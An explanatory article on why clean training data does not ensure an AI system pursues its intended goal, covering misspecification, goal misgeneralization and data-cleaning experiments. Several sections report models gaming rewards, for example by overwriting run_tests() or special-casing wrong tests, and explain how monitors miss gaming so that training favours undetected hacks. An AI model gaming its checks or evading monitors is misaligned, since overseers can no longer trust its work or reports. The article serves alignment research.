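# Why clean training data does not guarantee that an AI system pursues the intended goal

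## What a trained system optimises and where the data enters

Engineers build a machine learning system by choosing a numerical measure of success, collecting examples (or letting the system gather its own experience), and running a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers until the measure improves. They do not write out the behaviour they want, so the finished system depends on all of these choices, not just the data. A system can therefore learn from accurate, carefully selected records and still pursue something its designers did not want. For example, a news site's recommender trained on a flawless log of readers' clicks may fill the page with stories that attract clicks without informing anyone.

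Engineers and regulators often respond to such behaviour by changing the data. They remove part of it, require older records, or replace individual records with averages. These changes work when the behaviour came from the data. Telling whether it did requires knowing which parts of a trained system's behaviour come from the data and which come from elsewhere.

### The parts of a training process

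The *data* may be pairs of inputs and correct answers, or records of actions and what followed them. The *specified objective* turns performance on that data into a number, called a loss if training lowers it and a reward if training raises it. The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its actions or outputs, and today it is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The *optimiser* adjusts the policy, typically by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates a small change to each parameter that would improve the specified objective and then makes that change.

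For prediction from labelled examples the whole arrangement fits on one line. Given n records, each with an input x and a label y, training looks for the function f that makes this average as small as possible:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The records supply the x's and y's, and the engineers choose ℓ, which sets how heavily each kind of mistake is penalised. They would like to minimise the same average over the whole population of cases, but use the n records as a stand-in.

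A mature theory describes how close training comes to the best result. Its older form described a trade-off between two errors. Approximation error arises because the chosen family of functions may not contain the best predictor, and estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample instead of the whole population. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added optimisation error, which arises when the optimiser stops short of the best fit. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, bound a trained network's expected excess loss by the sum of the approximation error, the optimisation error, and twice the largest gap, over every network in the family, between average loss on the sample and average loss in the population.

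Extra records affect the last of those terms. As *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains, a larger n makes the sample average a better approximation of the population average, though reaching the same optimisation error will probably also take more computation. All three errors are measured in ℓ. If they all fell to zero, the result would be the best possible predictor as measured by ℓ, and the theory takes ℓ as given.

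Many settings of the parameters can fit the same records equally well and still behave differently on new inputs. The formula does not determine which of these settings emerges. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), that depends on the model's *inductive biases* (its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

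### Two gaps between the wish and the result

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *specified objective* is the loss or reward that training optimises. The *learned goal* is the aim that best explains what the trained system does, including in situations it did not meet in training. This last term describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition, for example, does not require the model to represent a goal internally or desire to reach it.

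*Misspecification* is a difference between the intended goal and the specified objective. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to correspond to the designer's actual preferences. In their hypothetical example, a policy is rewarded for making money on the stock market and earns the most reward by illegal manipulation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a sharper definition, in which a reward is misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. Under this definition, a reward with an unusual scale is not misspecified if it preserves that order.

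*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system trained with a correct objective competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. The reward is correct and every training record is accurate, but every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors or, just as skilfully, for the red objects.

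Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the effect in game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they name two conditions for it. Training must be varied enough to build robust skill, and some *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the real target, must track the target in training but diverge from it later. They call both conditions weak because almost any realistic task meets them. Whether an agent then learns the proxy depends mostly on inductive biases, and they expect agents to learn the proxy when it uses simpler features or yields reward more often than the real target.

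Hubinger and colleagues coined "outer alignment" for the problem of matching the specified objective to the intended goal, and "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the objective inside the trained system to the specified one. The term "goal misgeneralization" comes from Shah and colleagues; Langosco and colleagues adopted it in place of their own "objective robustness failure". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites Rudner and Toner's 2021 work for "goal misspecification".

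Bengio and colleagues equate misspecification with a failure of outer alignment, but describe misgeneralization only as "related to" inner misalignment. This caution is justified because Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment for networks that themselves search over possible plans or outputs, and a network can misgeneralize without such a search.

### Three meanings of "clean"

People who call data clean may mean that its labels are correct, that it fairly samples the situations it should represent, or that unwanted content has been removed. Data can have one of these properties without the others, as a real recommender shows. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studies article recommendation for the Today Module, then the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page.

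Their labels recorded whether a reader clicked the highlighted story, which a server can log with hardly any error. They diverted a random share of visits in May 2009 and showed those readers articles drawn at random from the pool, so that the log would not be skewed towards articles an earlier system had tended to display. They also counted only clicks on the main story position, to keep the effects of page layout out of the data. The test week had about 36 million such events. Human editors curated the pool of articles and refreshed it every hour.

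Any one of these could have failed while the other two held. A perfect click log might cover only the articles that an old system favoured, and a curated pool might come with corrupted logs. Data is fully clean when all three hold, and here they roughly did.

Li and colleagues chose the objective separately. They set a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected payoff was its click-through rate. Their algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard method that ignored who the reader was. They had set out to maximise clicks, so the objective matched their stated aim. It would have been misspecified if the publisher had wanted the panel to inform people.

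### The argument in symbols

Let U be the value of a policy by the intended goal, r the specified reward, and p the policy that training produces from n records. Then

U(best for U) − U(p) = [U(best for U) − U(best for r)] + [U(best for r) − U(p)]

The left side is the total shortfall, the difference between what the designers could have had and what they got. The right side subtracts U(best for r) and adds it back, so the equation holds for any values.

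The first bracket may be called the *objective shortfall*. It is the value lost by aiming at r, even with perfect aim. It cannot be negative, because by the measure U no policy beats the best one for U. It also contains no data: neither n nor p occurs in it, and correcting labels, rebalancing the sample or filtering the log leaves it where it was. (Editors who take an article out of the live pool are doing something else. They remove an option from every policy, and that can change which policy is best for r.)

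Data enters through the second bracket, the *training shortfall*. As records become more numerous and cleaner, p comes closer to the best policy for r and this bracket shrinks towards zero. The bracket can be positive or negative, because a policy that collects less r than the best one may do worse or better by the intended goal.

In an invented example with three stories, 8 of every 100 readers who see the celebrity story click and 1 comes away informed. For the council budget story the figures are 5 and 4, and for the slideshow 2 and 0. The budget story is best under U and the celebrity story is best under r, so the objective shortfall is 4 − 1 = 3 throughout.

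| Records | Story shown | Clicks per 100 | Informed per 100 | Objective shortfall | Training shortfall | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few: a lucky run of clicks misleads the system | Slideshow | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| More: the two leading stories look alike | Celebrity and budget, half each | 6.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Many: click rates are exact | Celebrity | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

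At first, adding records increases both clicks and the number of informed readers. With still more data, the estimates of click rates and the clicks themselves keep improving, but the number of informed readers falls from 2.5 to 1 because there is less noise to keep the system from optimising a bad objective. An engineer who cleans a dataset and sees the system get worse may suspect a mistake in the cleaning, when the cleaning has let the system reach what scores highest under r.

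The usual guarantees offer no protection, because they concern r. Li and colleagues, for example, define *regret* as the difference in expected clicks between the best possible policy and the one being used. They note that, in the basic version of the problem, a simple method that tries random articles at a suitably declining rate will drive regret per visit to zero. With these three stories, that method is guaranteed to end in the bottom row.

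Experiments have found the same reversal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), larger models earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Longer training at first raised both rewards, then lowered the true reward. In one test, agents with better observations earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward. These experiments varied the agents' capability but not the cleanliness of the training records, so they are evidence that the training shortfall can be negative, but only indirect evidence about data cleaning.

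*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward can start to drop. The rule prevented the drop in every case, but the average loss of reward from stopping early was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

### What the argument assumes

The argument treats r as fixed independently of the data, which is true when r is a payoff of 1 per click. But when the reward is itself made of labels, as when engineers fit it to people's judgements of a system's outputs, better data can reduce the objective shortfall too. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that when the proxy is an estimate of the true objective, a smaller estimation error means less regret. Overestimates do more damage than underestimates because an optimiser picks out the options that the estimate overrates. *Revisiting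 scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise treats the amount of preference data (records of which of two outputs a person judged better) as a limit on the reward a system can attain. Both results depend on judgements that track the intended goal, because if people consistently judge the wrong quality, more judgements only improve the estimate of that quality.

The argument also assumes that training finds the best policy for r. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a trained system fails to satisfy its learning objective, which is itself at best a proxy for the true goal. Part of the reason is that approximation and optimisation errors can remain even with unlimited records.

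Ties between policies are a harder problem. In the mazes with red doors, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both earn the maximum, so both are "best for r", and a million more accurate records from the same mazes would not separate them. The equation remains true, but the training shortfall in the new mazes may no longer vanish as n grows. Data from different mazes, some with blue doors, could still help because the sample would be more representative, which correct labels and filtering do not ensure.

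Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. If the scoring part is systematically biased, better predictions can increase goal misgeneralization, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

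## Telling a fault in the data from a fault in the objective

A system's misbehaviour rarely shows whether the fault is in the data or the objective. A recommender that fills its page with celebrity news may have too little data to tell the stories apart, or it may have enough data but an objective that counts only clicks.

An engineer can find out which by working through four steps before changing the data:

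1. Write down the specified objective exactly as the training code computes it, including small penalties and any discount on later rewards.
2. Ask which behaviour would score highest on that objective, given unlimited perfect data.
3. Compare that behaviour with the intended goal. A conflict between them means misspecification.
4. Sort the failure that actually occurred into estimation error (too few records), incomplete optimisation (training that stopped short), misspecification, or a wrong learned goal.

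Step 4 matters even when step 3 reveals a conflict, because a system with a bad objective can still fail for another reason.

### The unlimited-data test

Step 2 is a thought experiment, so it needs no training run. For a news panel with a payoff of 1 per click, the answer is the page that draws the most clicks, and a publisher can judge that page without collecting more data.

Hubinger uses the same idea to define outer alignment in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", has an aim that would not lead it to actions people judge bad or dangerous. His example of an objective that is not outer aligned is maximising paperclips.

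Readers of the post asked Hubinger which data he meant, since a model could score perfectly on any finite set of records by memorising them. He answered that the model must respond optimally to every input it receives, including those it receives in use. This means the test evaluates only the objective. In the mazes with red doors, the reward for reaching a door passes the test, so rewriting that reward would not be the obvious remedy for an agent that heads for red objects.

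The test's result can also change with the actions available to the system. One reader imagined a robot whose objective is to win at chess. A weak robot looks for good moves, while a more capable one might drug its opponent's tea. An engineer therefore has to run the test with the actions the system will have once it is deployed. Hubinger also conceded that a reward may have no clear value in situations far from those it was written for, and in those situations the test gives no result.

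### Scoring a better behaviour

For most real systems nobody can work out the best policy. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, offers a substitute that needs only one example of better behaviour. His case is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. Its landings are bumpier than a human pilot's, and the engineers do not know whether to blame the learning algorithm or the reward function R, which someone chose by hand to trade off smoothness, accuracy and safety. Ng's advice is to score both landings under R and check whether

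R(human landing) > R(system's landing)

If the reward scores the human landing higher than the system's, it ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better one. If the human landing scores the same or lower, the reward is at fault. The human landing only has to be better than the system's, not the best possible. Ng recommends repeating the comparison over many errors and counting the results. If 95% of the errors trace to the scoring function, a perfect optimiser would remove only about 5% of them.

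Ng sorts remedies the same way in lecture slides. Running gradient descent for longer fixes the optimiser, and changing the weight on a penalty term fixes the objective. A team that guesses wrong about which is at fault can waste effort on a part that already works.

When the inequality holds, it rules out a fault in the reward only for the two behaviours compared. Some other behaviour may score higher than both and be worse than either. Three other faults also remain possible, and distinguishing them requires other evidence.

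| Faults to separate | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Estimation error or incomplete optimisation | A good score on the training records but a poor one on fresh records of the same kind points to estimation error. A poor score on the training records themselves points to incomplete optimisation. |
| Estimation error or misspecification | Under estimation error, more records improve both the score and the intended outcome. Under misspecification, the score improves while the intended outcome stalls or falls. |
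| Estimation error or wrong learned goal | More records from the same situations reduce estimation error. A wrong learned goal can survive them and appears as skilful behaviour in situations that training left out. |
| Incomplete optimisation or misspecification | Score a better behaviour under the written objective. If it beats the system's own score, suspect the optimiser; if not, suspect the objective. |
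| Incomplete optimisation or wrong learned goal | A poor score in the training situations points to incomplete optimisation. A near-perfect score there, with competent pursuit of something else in new situations, points to a wrong learned goal. |
| Misspecification or wrong learned goal | Score the unwanted behaviour in the situation where it occurred. A high score points to misspecification and a low one to a wrong learned goal. |

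The rows that depend on competence are the least certain. A commenter on Hubinger's post expected performance to rise smoothly with computing power, data and model size, leaving no clear line between a system that lacks skill and one that has the wrong aim.

### One behaviour with two causes

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool small enough that the best policy can be computed exactly. An agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and is meant to reach a goal cell in the opposite corner, which gives a reward of 10. Each step on the way carries a penalty of 0.1. Two pit cells end the episode, normally with a penalty of 10. The agent estimates the future reward from each move in each cell, corrects the estimate after every move, and moves at random 30% of the time. A discount factor of 0.95 makes a reward count for 5% less for each step it is delayed.

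Jueng then replaced the pit penalty with a reward, first +5 and later +20, and trained ten agents on each version for 600 episodes. All twenty agents learned to walk into a pit.

The best route to the goal takes eight steps, of which seven cost 0.1 and the last pays 10. The nearest pit is four steps away. With R for the pit reward, the discounted totals are

goal route: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

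pit route: 0.95³ × R − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285

Jueng found by numerical search that the two routes are worth the same when the pit reward, R, is 7.774. When R is 5, the pit route is worth about 4.0, so the best policy still goes to the goal. When R is 20, the pit route is worth 16.86, and the best policy goes to the pit.

The agents trained with +5 were therefore performing badly on the reward as written. Every one of their training episodes ended in a pit, which was closer than the goal, so they never learned how much reward the goal gave. Jueng calls this a failure of exploration. It is a case of incomplete optimisation, and it is also a gap in the data, because these agents gather their own. A sensible remedy would be to give them experience of the goal, for example by starting some episodes near it. The agents trained with +20 had found the best policy for a bad reward.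 Better training would only make them reach the pit more reliably, so someone has to change the reward value.

Ng's comparison gives the same results here, since 6.38 is more than 4.0 and less than 16.86. But suppose an agent in the +20 grid had learned to circle forever, with a reward of −0.1 a step and a discounted total of −2. The goal route would beat that score, so the comparison would attribute the failure to the optimiser, and a better optimiser would then send the agent into the pit. Ng's test detects the bad reward only after an agent has exploited it, whereas computing the best policy reveals it at the start.

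The grid also shows why step 1 requires every detail. Without the discount, the threshold would be 9.6 instead of 7.774, so a pit reward of 9 is harmless without the discount but misspecified with it. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 result as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward in a way that defeats the intended goal.

### When the labels are the reward

In the grid, anyone can write down the objective without looking at the data. This isn't possible in much of language model training, because a model earns its reward when its answer matches a stored answer or its program passes stored tests. Correcting a stored answer therefore changes the reward. A critic could object that in such cases there is no distinction between fixing the data and fixing the objective.

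SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 programming tasks for training coding agents, illustrates this. Each task gives the agent a code repository and a user's description of a bug or missing feature. The agent's proposed change to the code scores 1 if it passes a set of hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The tests come from the developers' own fix. Before adding a task, the builders checked that this fix passes the tests and that the original code fails them, but that check cannot detect a test that rejects other correct fixes.

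In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that reject reasonable fixes. A Claude model and a GPT model rated each check that failed before the developers' fix and had to pass after it. When either model suspected a check, coding agents wrote patches that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix in the suspect detail. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected such a patch and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. They found errors in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). They repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue and discarded the others, which left 1,087 tasks, 184 of them repaired.

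The errors were concentrated in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 original tasks, a test rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the base model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For example, one issue reported a missing error, but the hidden test also required the exact wording of the error message. The base model failed all eight attempts at this task, but solved it in seven of eight once the issue included the wording.

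The verdicts depend partly on how the models judge what an issue leaves unspecified. Two of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed that 33 of 45 suspected errors were errors. Human labels from an earlier project showed a similar contrast, 61% versus 21%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets matched in difficulty. The filtered set replaced the never-solved original tasks with tasks that the model sometimes solved, a substitution developers often make. The last set added tests designed to catch wrong patches. The scores below are the percentage of attempts that solved new tasks from two benchmarks.

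| Training set | Training reward (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 52.1 | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, filtered | 60.6 | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 57.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with added tests | below 57.8 | 62.6 | 57.3 |

The audited tasks gave gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points over the original tasks on the two benchmarks. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. The filtered set showed no average gain over the original set, but that result depends on one poor run. Without it, the filtered set would have beaten the original set but not the audited one.

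The filter does so little because of how the model is trained. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training shifts it towards those that earned more reward than the group's average. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task. Flawed tasks that the model never solved supplied only 0.9% of the groups it learned from. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5%, and the filter kept all of those. In one, the issue called for a deprecation warning without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required the developers' own sentence. Training on that task favoured attempts that reproduced the sentence over equally good fixes that did not.

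Tests can also accept wrong patches, and at least 26% of the passing patches on the audited tasks were wrong. The added tests caught about a quarter of these, but training with them did not detectably change benchmark scores. On the tasks with added tests, the training reward fell by 13 points. Applying the same tests to patches from models trained without them lowered the reward by about as much, so training with the tests had hardly changed the model's behaviour. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so benchmark scores could not have shown a fall in such patches.

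Training reward did not indicate which data was better. The filtered set had the highest training reward in the table but the smallest average gain on the benchmarks. Training reward depends on the same labels that may be wrong, so it cannot be used to check them.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports the same problem in mathematics. A model trained on wrong stored answers earned 149% more training reward than one trained on correct answers, because the wrong answers came from the base model's own mistakes, which it could easily reproduce. Earlier work had suggested that wrong answers do little harm. Zhu and Kang re-checked the data behind that claim and removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers that were right or could not be confirmed as wrong. Training on the remaining wrong answers lowered accuracy by 8 to 10% compared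 with training on correct ones.

Those figures are for training sets in which every label is wrong. With 10% of labels wrong, the drop was 1.5%. With half wrong, models trained with five algorithms meant to make training more stable or more tolerant of noise still scored 3.1 to 7.3% lower than models trained the ordinary way on clean data. Human mistakes also lowered scores. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples that pair a question with a database query, and models trained on the uncorrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1% lower than those trained on the corrected set.

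### What cleaning labels can correct

So the critic is right that cleaning labels can repair an objective, but cleaning requires a standard of correctness that is independent of the labels. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it resolved the problem described in the issue and broke nothing else, and they found errors where the tests departed from that standard. If they had defined a correct patch as one that passes the hidden tests, they would have found no errors to clean.

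When labels define the reward, an engineer can apply the unlimited-data test twice, first assuming endless records from the present labelling process and then assuming endless records that follow the labelling rule exactly. Cleaning can remove the difference between the two results but not a difference between the second result and the intended goal, so it can fix only part of the objective shortfall.

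Purely random errors don't necessarily change the best policy. Suppose a checker rejects a correct answer with probability a and accepts a wrong one with probability b, regardless of what else the answer contains. The average reward is then 1 − a for a correct answer and b for a wrong one. Correct answers have the higher average reward as long as a + b is less than 1, so with enough data the random errors average out.

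Errors that follow a pattern do not average out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker for decimal arithmetic. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly affected final accuracy. Rejecting every answer in English also only slowed training, though one model got around the checker by answering in Chinese. Accepting wrong answers was more damaging. When the checker accepted any output containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted any output containing "python", the model learned to write code with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

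A wrong stored answer rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, while a randomly erring checker's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. This difference helps explain why the random errors were harmless but Zhu and Kang found losses.

An overall error rate does not predict the damage either. Egashira and colleagues first let the checker accept answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. When they let it accept such answers on only one side, there were fewer errors at the start, but training ended worse. Using a perfect checker at one step in ten mostly fixed the early plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step.

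Relabelling data cannot correct a wrong rule. In another of Zhu and Kang's experiments, the model earned a reward for putting its final answer in a box, whether or not the answer was right. The labels followed this rule perfectly, yet the resulting model did little better than one trained on answers that were all wrong. Raters who share a bias, or tests that a model can exploit, cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' rule would also cause it for an employer who also wants readable code, because a patch can resolve the issue and break nothing but still be impossible to maintain.

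## Restricting or filtering the training data

Deleting suspect records is cheaper than relabelling them, so teams often try it first. In the training formula, deletion gives each record a weight w, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if it goes. Training then minimises

[w₁ × ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙ × ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Restricting or filtering the training data changes which examples the system learns from, so the system may lack information that appeared only in the deleted records. Neither method changes ℓ, the rule that scores each output.

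Suppose the publisher with three stories deletes every record of the celebrity story from the click log but still lets the system show that story to visitors. The system has no estimate of the story's click rate, so it may lead with the more informative budget story. But once it has shown the celebrity story to enough visitors, it relearns how often they click and goes back to leading with that story.

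Deleting data can have a deeper effect on a system that learns by imitation. In *pretraining*, the long first stage of a language model's training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The loss is lower when the model's predictions match that text better, so deleting some of the text changes what the model imitates, even though the loss function stays the same.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a filter acts on attempts the model has already made. The filter can stop a behaviour from being reinforced, but the model can already produce it.

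### Discarding gamed attempts during reinforcement learning

*Steering RL Training* tests filters of this kind on a Qwen language model that learns to solve coding problems. The model can cheat by overwriting run_tests(), the function that evaluates its answers. With no safeguard, it learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 training steps in every observed run, and it cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation.

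Two of the safeguards rely on a monitor that flags suspect attempts. One subtracts a penalty from the reward of a flagged attempt, which changes the specified objective. The other, called screening, keeps flagged attempts out of the training update and does not change the reward.

An example shows how they differ. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times, with one honest success, three gamed passes and four honest failures. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Training strengthens each attempt in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average reward of the attempts used in training. The penalty reduces a flagged attempt's reward to −1.

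| Safeguard | Honest success | Flagged gamed pass | Missed gamed pass | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | – | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Screening, all three flagged | +0.8 | 0 | – | −0.2 |
| Screening, one missed | +0.67 | 0 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Penalty, all three flagged | +1.25 | −0.75 | – | +0.25 |

Screening stops training from strengthening the flagged attempts but, unlike the penalty, does not directly weaken them. If the monitor misses one gamed pass, training strengthens that attempt more than it would have with no filter (+0.67 instead of +0.5), because fewer successes remain to raise the average. The total push towards gaming still falls, from 1.5 to 0.67, but all of it now goes to gaming that the monitor cannot detect. Because the monitor's mistakes have this effect, it is useful that *Steering RL Training* includes monitors of different kinds and accuracy. One has perfect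 knowledge, one has deliberately reduced accuracy, one is a language model judge, and one is a probe that looks for signs of gaming in the model's internal activity.

### Training on honest answers only

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a monitor with no misses would solve the problem. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Each coding problem included test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

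The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini answered the problems under a system prompt (a standing instruction) to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing wrong ones. It gamed the tests in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, used a language model judge to remove any remaining hacks, and inspected the results by hand. This left 146 examples.
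3. They removed the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the problems and the honest answers.

After fine-tuning, the model gamed the tests significantly more often than before on new problems from the same collection. When the researchers kept the system prompt during fine-tuning instead of changing it, gaming fell. They call the change of prompt *re-contextualization*.

The examples included the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. In Azarbal and colleagues' analysis, the model mentioned the test cases in 50% of these reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as incorrect in 20%. In the trace for the smallest-number problem, the model noted that the test was wrong and considered adding a condition to get around it, then wrote the correct function. But of ten traces drawn at random, the researchers judged seven innocent, one borderline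 and two suspicious.

Fine-tuning other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed the tests before fine-tuning. In every model, removing the system prompt resulted in more gaming than keeping it.

Fine-tuning on honest answers can have two opposing effects. It can make reasoning about the tests more common, and it can make any given line of reasoning less likely to end in a hack. These invented figures show how the same training can then raise gaming in one model and lower it in another:

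| Model | Traces that dwell on the tests | Gaming after those traces | Gaming after other traces | Overall gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low starting rate, before training | 10% | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| High starting rate, before training | 60% | 40% | 10% | 28% |
| Either model, after training | 50% | 30% | 7.5% | 19% |

A model that imitated the honest answers perfectly would often write about the tests but would never game them. The objective therefore passes the unlimited-data test for gaming, and the failure comes from how a model generalises from 146 examples. For this reason, one reader of the post expected much longer training to reduce gaming, perhaps to zero.

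### The dispute over the cause

Turner attributes the result to *reinforced reasoning*, meaning that training strengthens the computations that led to an approved answer, including those that a grader of final answers never evaluates. Another reader thought the experiment showed only that training on a line of written reasoning makes the model write such reasoning more often. In this reader's view, the internal computation that training strengthens may not be the one that first produced the words.

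A second possible cause is a hidden signal, a statistical trace of the system prompt that remains in the answers but is unrelated to their meaning. Azarbal and colleagues expected such a signal to have no effect on a base model other than the one that wrote the answers. In every model they tried, removing the prompt led to more gaming than keeping it, so they concluded that hidden signals could not be the whole cause. They said hidden signals might still add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the data and showed the strongest effect.

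Other readers suspected that the filter might have missed a few hacks, since a language model judge makes mistakes. The researchers replied that they had searched the small dataset by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model chose between a gamed program and an honest one, so no judge was needed.

Another objection is that filtering may mostly remove problems on which gaming comes naturally, leaving examples that pair talk of gaming with problems that offer little chance to do it. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this risk, because even when the model often games a problem, at least one of the ten answers is usually honest.

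Readers also disputed the claim that the training and test data came from the same distribution. The problems did, but the filter removed every hack from the training answers and none from the model's answers in the evaluation. The training answers also came from a prompt that the model no longer received. The data was clean in that it had correct labels and no unwanted content, but it did not fairly represent how the model answers without the prompt.

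Fine-tuning on the answers without their reasoning would help settle the question, and the researchers agreed that the test would be valuable. A reader also suggested selecting traces that do not mention the tests. One of the researchers predicted that if this halved the mentions, the effect would shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

The experiment covers only this coding task and its multiple-choice variant, and Azarbal and colleagues say that the mechanism they describe is almost certainly not why leading models game their rewards today. Still, the result means that checking the final answers is not enough for someone retraining a model on its own filtered outputs. The model also learns from the reasoning in those outputs, and the prompt that produced an output can affect what the model learns.

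### Traits that pass through filtered data

The hidden-signal explanation comes from research on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait generates data unrelated to it, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student sometimes favours cats when they ask for its favourite animal.

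Those numbers contain no visible reference to cats, so a filter that looks for unwanted content has nothing to remove. The signal lies in which numbers the teacher tends to choose. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced most of the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens (words or pieces of text). Excluding those positions from training mostly removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in each response or paraphrasing the data also destroys the signal.

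Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, and their theory explains why that could matter. Here is a simplified version. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and the teacher's then change by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small parameter changes on the outputs for the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A small training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

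dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

So the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the number outputs. This holds even if the prompts have nothing to do with cats. Moving partly in the same direction can pass the trait to the student, but does not guarantee it. If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs differ for other reasons too, and the argument no longer applies.

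Later experiments have produced conflicting results about how far the effect extends. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen and Gemma chat models, which they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student that learned from a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The maximum was only 19.9% when the evaluation used a different system prompt, and about 13% when it used none.

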